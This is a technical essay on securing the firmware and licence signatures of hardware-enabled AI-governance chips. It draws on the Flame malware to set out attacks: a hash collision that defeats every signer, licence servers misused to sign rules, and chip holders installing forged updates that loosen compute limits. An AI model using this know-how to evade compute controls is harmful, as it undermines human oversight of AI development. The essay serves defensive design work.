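| Flame reused old files that Microsoft had signed | Chips refuse older firmware |
| Flame could withhold the repair | Chips stop when their licences expire |

The design handles the last two fairly well, with one possible gap. Petrie and Aarne mention putting numbers such as the training limit in a parameter file that fewer signers would need to approve. A chip's holder might combine new firmware with an old parameter file that set a higher limit, much as Flame's creators combined their own files with Microsoft's old ones. The chip should therefore refuse old parameter files too.

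### One collision for every signer

The pseudocode calculates one SHA-256 digest of the new firmware and checks every signature against it. Requiring several signatures therefore gives no protection against a collision. Suppose that the hash function had become as weak as MD5, that three of the five signers A, B, C, D and E must approve each update, and that a contractor with no vote writes the updates:

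1. The contractor writes two versions of an update. One limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and the other has no limit.
2. The contractor adds collision data to both, perhaps disguised as a table of constants, so that they have the same digest.
3. A, B and C examine the version with the limit, approve it and sign its digest.
4. The contractor attaches their signatures to the version without the limit. The chip finds three valid signatures and accepts it.

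Requiring all five signatures would not stop the contractor, because D and E would have signed the same digest. The contractor needs no keys, whereas a thief would have to steal them from three organisations. The signers' records would contain only the version they approved, just as Microsoft's records contained only the sibling certificate.

An inspector might miss the substitution too. If a chip identifies its rules by reporting the digest of its firmware, the approved and false versions produce the same report. The inspector could instead send the chip a random number and ask for a digest of that number followed by the firmware, which would differ between the two versions. But hardware that the update cannot change would have to compute this digest. Otherwise, the false firmware could keep a copy of the approved version and hash that instead.

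Nobody could carry out this attack today. The contractor needs a chosen-prefix collision for the full SHA-256 function, and nobody has published even an ordinary collision for it. Published attacks reach only shortened versions. No public AI work has changed this so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improvements of less than tenfold in attacks on the older SHA-1 and lists none for SHA-256.

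The weak hash function is therefore the least likely of Flame's failures to recur soon. If it did recur, it would be among the worst, because one calculation would defeat every signer at once. A fairly easy precaution is available.

### Random numbers from the signers

To prepare a collision, the contractor must know in advance exactly what the signers will hash. Randomised hashing keeps the contractor from knowing this. Each signer waits for the final file, chooses a secret random number, hashes the number followed by the file, and signs that digest. The signer then publishes the number with the signature so that the chip can repeat the calculation.

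This protects the file the same way a random serial number protects a certificate. The contractor can't prepare a collision in advance because they see the number only after the signer has signed.

The precaution also works if one of the signers is dishonest. Suppose D is dishonest and wrote the update. D could openly sign the false version but would still need two more signatures, and D could not transfer those from the version the others approved.

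The numbers have to come from the signers, because a number that the contractor supplied, or that everyone knew in advance, would give no protection. The chip would also have to hash the file once for each signature, which is little work for an occasional update.

SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS, three signature schemes approved in US standards, hash an unpredictable value together with the message. But Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode gives the signature check a finished SHA-256 digest instead of the file. If two files share that digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other, even with a random value added afterwards. The pseudocode would need a small change so that the signers and the chip run the signature scheme on the whole file.

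### Models and data that a chip would hash

FlexHEG chips might use digests to identify firmware and other data. The developer whom the rules are supposed to restrict would often supply the other data.

| What the chip or an authority hashes | Purpose | What a collision could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | To confirm that an auditor has inspected it | Using different data, such as hidden results from an earlier training run |
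| Snapshots of the chip's memory | To let auditors reconstruct a computation later | Showing the auditors a different computation |
| An approved model | To let a chip run it without an operating licence | Running a different model |

Approved models seem the most exposed to a collision attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that authorities could sign particular models as safe, so that even the baseline rules would allow them. A model is mostly billions of numbers that look random to a human reader, so collision data would be at least as easy to hide there as in the public keys that Flame's creators and the RapidSSL group used. An authority that signs models should therefore add its own random number to each one.

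Memory snapshots are harder to exploit because the chip would take them at random times, and the developer could not easily predict their exact contents. For training data, the chip could choose a random number when the data arrives and hash it together with the data. An auditor who had kept the data could then recompute the hash with the same number.

### A licence server that can sign rules

Operating licences resemble Terminal Server certificates more closely than rule updates do. If a million chips each needed a new licence every day, the service would have to issue about 12 a second. Nobody could review requests at that rate, so a server would have to sign the licences automatically, with its key available at all times. Rule signers might sign once a month, so they could keep their keys offline in a safe.

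The applicant would also influence what the server signs. A request might include the chip's identity, its firmware version and the size of its cluster. For a large training run, the authority might have to approve a description that the developer wrote. Microsoft's licensing service also signed material from applicants, which was dangerous because its certificates could do more than license software.

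A chip could repeat this mistake if its licence keys and rule keys shared a trust anchor. If each authority used its main key to certify a licence server, and the chip accepted any rule whose signature led back to that key, the licence server could sign rules on the authority's behalf. An intruder who controlled three such servers could then meet the three-of-five requirement without needing the main keys in the safes.

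Using the same key directly to sign both firmware and licences could be worse. The pseudocode checks signatures on a bare digest, which doesn't show whether the signer meant to approve firmware or a licence. If a licence server signed digests that applicants calculated themselves, as timestamping services do, an applicant could submit the digest of their own firmware and get back a valid signature on it.

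The chip can separate rules from licences most reliably by holding two lists of keys and never consulting the licence list when it checks a rule. Microsoft did something similar in 2012 when it moved licensing to a root that Windows does not trust. The signed data should also begin with a label such as "rule" or "licence", in case somebody puts a key on the wrong list. If designers add certificates later, they should restrict the licence server's certificate to licences and put that restriction in the chip or in a certificate above the server's, where someone who forged the server's certificate could not remove it.

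Separate keys would stop a licence server from writing new rules but not from keeping old ones in force. Someone with a stolen licence key could keep issuing licences that covered an old version of the firmware, so the chip would never need another update. A new rule would then have no effect on that chip, even if the whole group had approved it.

Requiring three signatures on every licence would stop someone with one stolen licence key from avoiding new rules, but the three automatic servers that sign might all have the same flaw. The chip could instead require both its daily licence and a monthly statement of the oldest acceptable firmware, signed by three of the five rule signers. Someone with a stolen licence key could then avoid a new rule for a month at most.

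### When the chip's holder wants the forgery

Flame's operators had to get into a victim's network, redirect its update requests and avoid its security software. The holder of an AI chip already controls the network and can deliver any file to the chip. If a forged update removed a rule the holder disliked, the holder would want to install it and would have no reason to report it. Outside laboratories discovered Flame on victims' machines, but outsiders might never see a forged update that the chip's holder installed willingly.

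Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because others might report it. They also point to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of people. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds, and one breaking it openly might use thousands of experts.

A forged update would be especially useful to such a state because it could work on every chip that trusted the same keys. Physical tampering takes time and equipment for each chip, and the state might need to modify thousands or millions of them.

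An attacker might also forge an update to disable someone else's chips. The danger is different, and so are the people who would benefit.

| | Forgery that loosens the rules | Forgery that disables chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The holder, who can do work that the rules forbid | A rival, or a criminal demanding payment |
| Delivery | The holder installs it | The attacker must get it past the holder's defences |
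| Discovery | Perhaps only through an inspection or an informant | Immediate, unless it causes subtle errors |
| Repair | The holder may resist it | The holder wants it, but the chips may be unable to load it |

The second kind is closer to Flame, because the victim is the person who holds the machine. A data diode would not help much, since it lets updates in. The holder could test each update on a few chips before installing it everywhere, but the licence may expire before the tests are finished.

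Requiring the holder's signature as well as the authorities' would make it harder for an outsider to disable chips. It would give the holder little new power, because they can already decline an update and accept that the chip will stop when its licence expires. It would not protect against a loosened rule, because the holder would willingly sign one.

If licences expire, an outside attacker who breaks into a data centre's network could also stop its chips by blocking new licences, without forging anything. Holders would therefore need a second way to receive them.

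Stronger signatures cannot reveal a loosened rule that is already in use. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding random physical inspections, rewards for informants and intelligence agency work as safeguards. Inspectors could also demand evidence of which rules a chip is running, though this works only if the forgery cannot falsify that evidence. These measures matter more for chips than for Windows, because most Windows owners want to know if something is wrong.

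### Signatures that have to last for years

A chip's signature scheme has to stay secure for as long as people use the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that AI chips remain useful for the most advanced work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation appears. Owners may keep them much longer for other work. Two results in 2026 show why designers should plan for the scheme to weaken during that time, although only one revealed a new mathematical weakness.

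HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, advanced it and eight other schemes to the third round of selection on 14 May 2026, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to round 3 of NIST's additional digital signatures process*. By then, HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Claude found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK depends on. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to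 attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security.

NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms that HAWK's designers withdrew it. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), they did so about 17 hours after the announcement. Anthropic had already told them of the attack in June.

Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that HAWK was less secure than hoped but not completely broken. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he adds that several earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week. So people might soon have found the weakness without AI. Nobody was relying on HAWK, and the designers could withdraw it, but a chip maker who had built it permanently into hardware could not have.

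The second result concerned RSA, the older scheme that Microsoft's certificates used, which is secure only while nobody can factor the modulus in the public key. On 19 September, Weis used Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number, and gives the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). The work took ten days and used as much computing time as running a single graphics processor for about 30 years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, counts it as the second record in 16 days.

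This record is less worrying than the attack on HAWK, because Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors and did not find a new weakness in RSA. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, estimates that a 2,048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder to break. At that rate, a million graphics processors would need about a million years to break one.

Quantum computers are the greater threat to RSA, and NIST plans to disallow it after 2035. If an attacker could forge RSA signatures, a group of five signers who all used RSA would be no safer than one, because the attacker could forge all five.

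### What the standards recommend for firmware

US standards offer several signature schemes that should resist quantum computers.

| Scheme | US standard | What its security depends on | Main drawback for a rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | FIPS 204 | Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions | HAWK also depended on lattices, though on a different problem |
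| SLH-DSA | FIPS 205 | A hash function | Large signatures and slow signing |
| LMS and XMSS | SP 800-208 | A hash function | The signer must never use the same one-time key twice |

CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's rules for national security systems, recommends LMS or XMSS for signing firmware and also permits ML-DSA. It leaves out SLH-DSA, although NIST approves it for general use.

An LMS or XMSS private key contains a fixed number of one-time keys, and each signature uses up one of them. If a signer restores an old backup and uses a one-time key again, an attacker who sees both signatures may be able to forge another. SP 800-208 therefore requires signers to keep these keys in hardware that does not let anyone copy them out. This suits a small group that signs a few rules a year, but each signer needs a plan for replacing broken hardware.

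The same schemes are poorly suited to signing licences. An LMS key of a common size can make 2^20 signatures, or just over a million. A service that issued daily licences to a million chips would run out of signatures in about 25 hours. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA have no such practical limit, so licence servers could use one of them even if the rule signers used LMS.

SLH-DSA would also suit rule signing, because the signer doesn't have to keep track of one-time keys and a signature of several kilobytes adds little to a firmware file. NIST may make it more convenient by adding versions for keys that sign only a limited number of times. Comments on these versions appeared on NIST's public mailing list, *pqc-forum*, in June 2026.

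The case for hash-based signatures has become stronger since the attack on HAWK. Anthropic said in July that the attack did not affect other lattice schemes. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a panel of cryptographers called CIRG had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography by 1 December. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that month reportedly did not affect ML-DSA or the other US quantum-resistant standards. Still, a chip already depends on a hash function to check its firmware. If its rule signatures also depend only on hash functions, a discovery about lattices cannot endanger them.

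### Should a chip be able to change its algorithms?

A chip that could change its signature scheme could replace a broken one, whereas PCs whose Boot Guard keys have leaked have to keep using them. Petrie and Aarne would let updates alter the approval procedure, which presumably includes the signature scheme.

The chip has to check such an update with the old scheme, so attackers who can already forge the old signatures can send a replacement of their own. The signers therefore need to make the change before anyone exploits the weakness. HAWK's designers had four to eight weeks of private warning, but a government that found a similar weakness might tell nobody. A holder who hoped to exploit the weakness could also delay the update until their licence ran out.

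Supporting more schemes has risks too. Each added scheme needs more code, and a bug in the code that the chip runs first may be impossible to patch. If the chip accepts a signature from any one of several schemes, an attacker can choose the weakest. Flame did something similar when it forced Windows Update to fall back from HTTPS to HTTP. New schemes also give engineers more chances to use a sound algorithm for the wrong purpose, as AMD did in the case of the EntrySign vulnerability.

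One compromise is for the signers to use different schemes. If three of five signatures were required, A and B could use ML-DSA, C and D could use SLH-DSA, and E could use LMS. Breaking ML-DSA would give an attacker only two signatures. But the attacker would need help from just one of the other three signers, while an honest repair would need all three. SLH-DSA and LMS could also fail together if they used the same hash function and someone found a serious enough weakness in it.

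It seems safer for every signer to use both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and for the chip to reject an update unless both signatures are valid. An attacker would then have to break both schemes. If only ML-DSA failed, SLH-DSA would still protect the update that replaced ML-DSA. Each scheme would have to process the whole firmware file rather than a shared SHA-256 digest, because a collision in that digest would defeat both. The main drawback is that a bug in the chip's code for either scheme could make the chip reject genuine updates, including the one meant to fix the bug.
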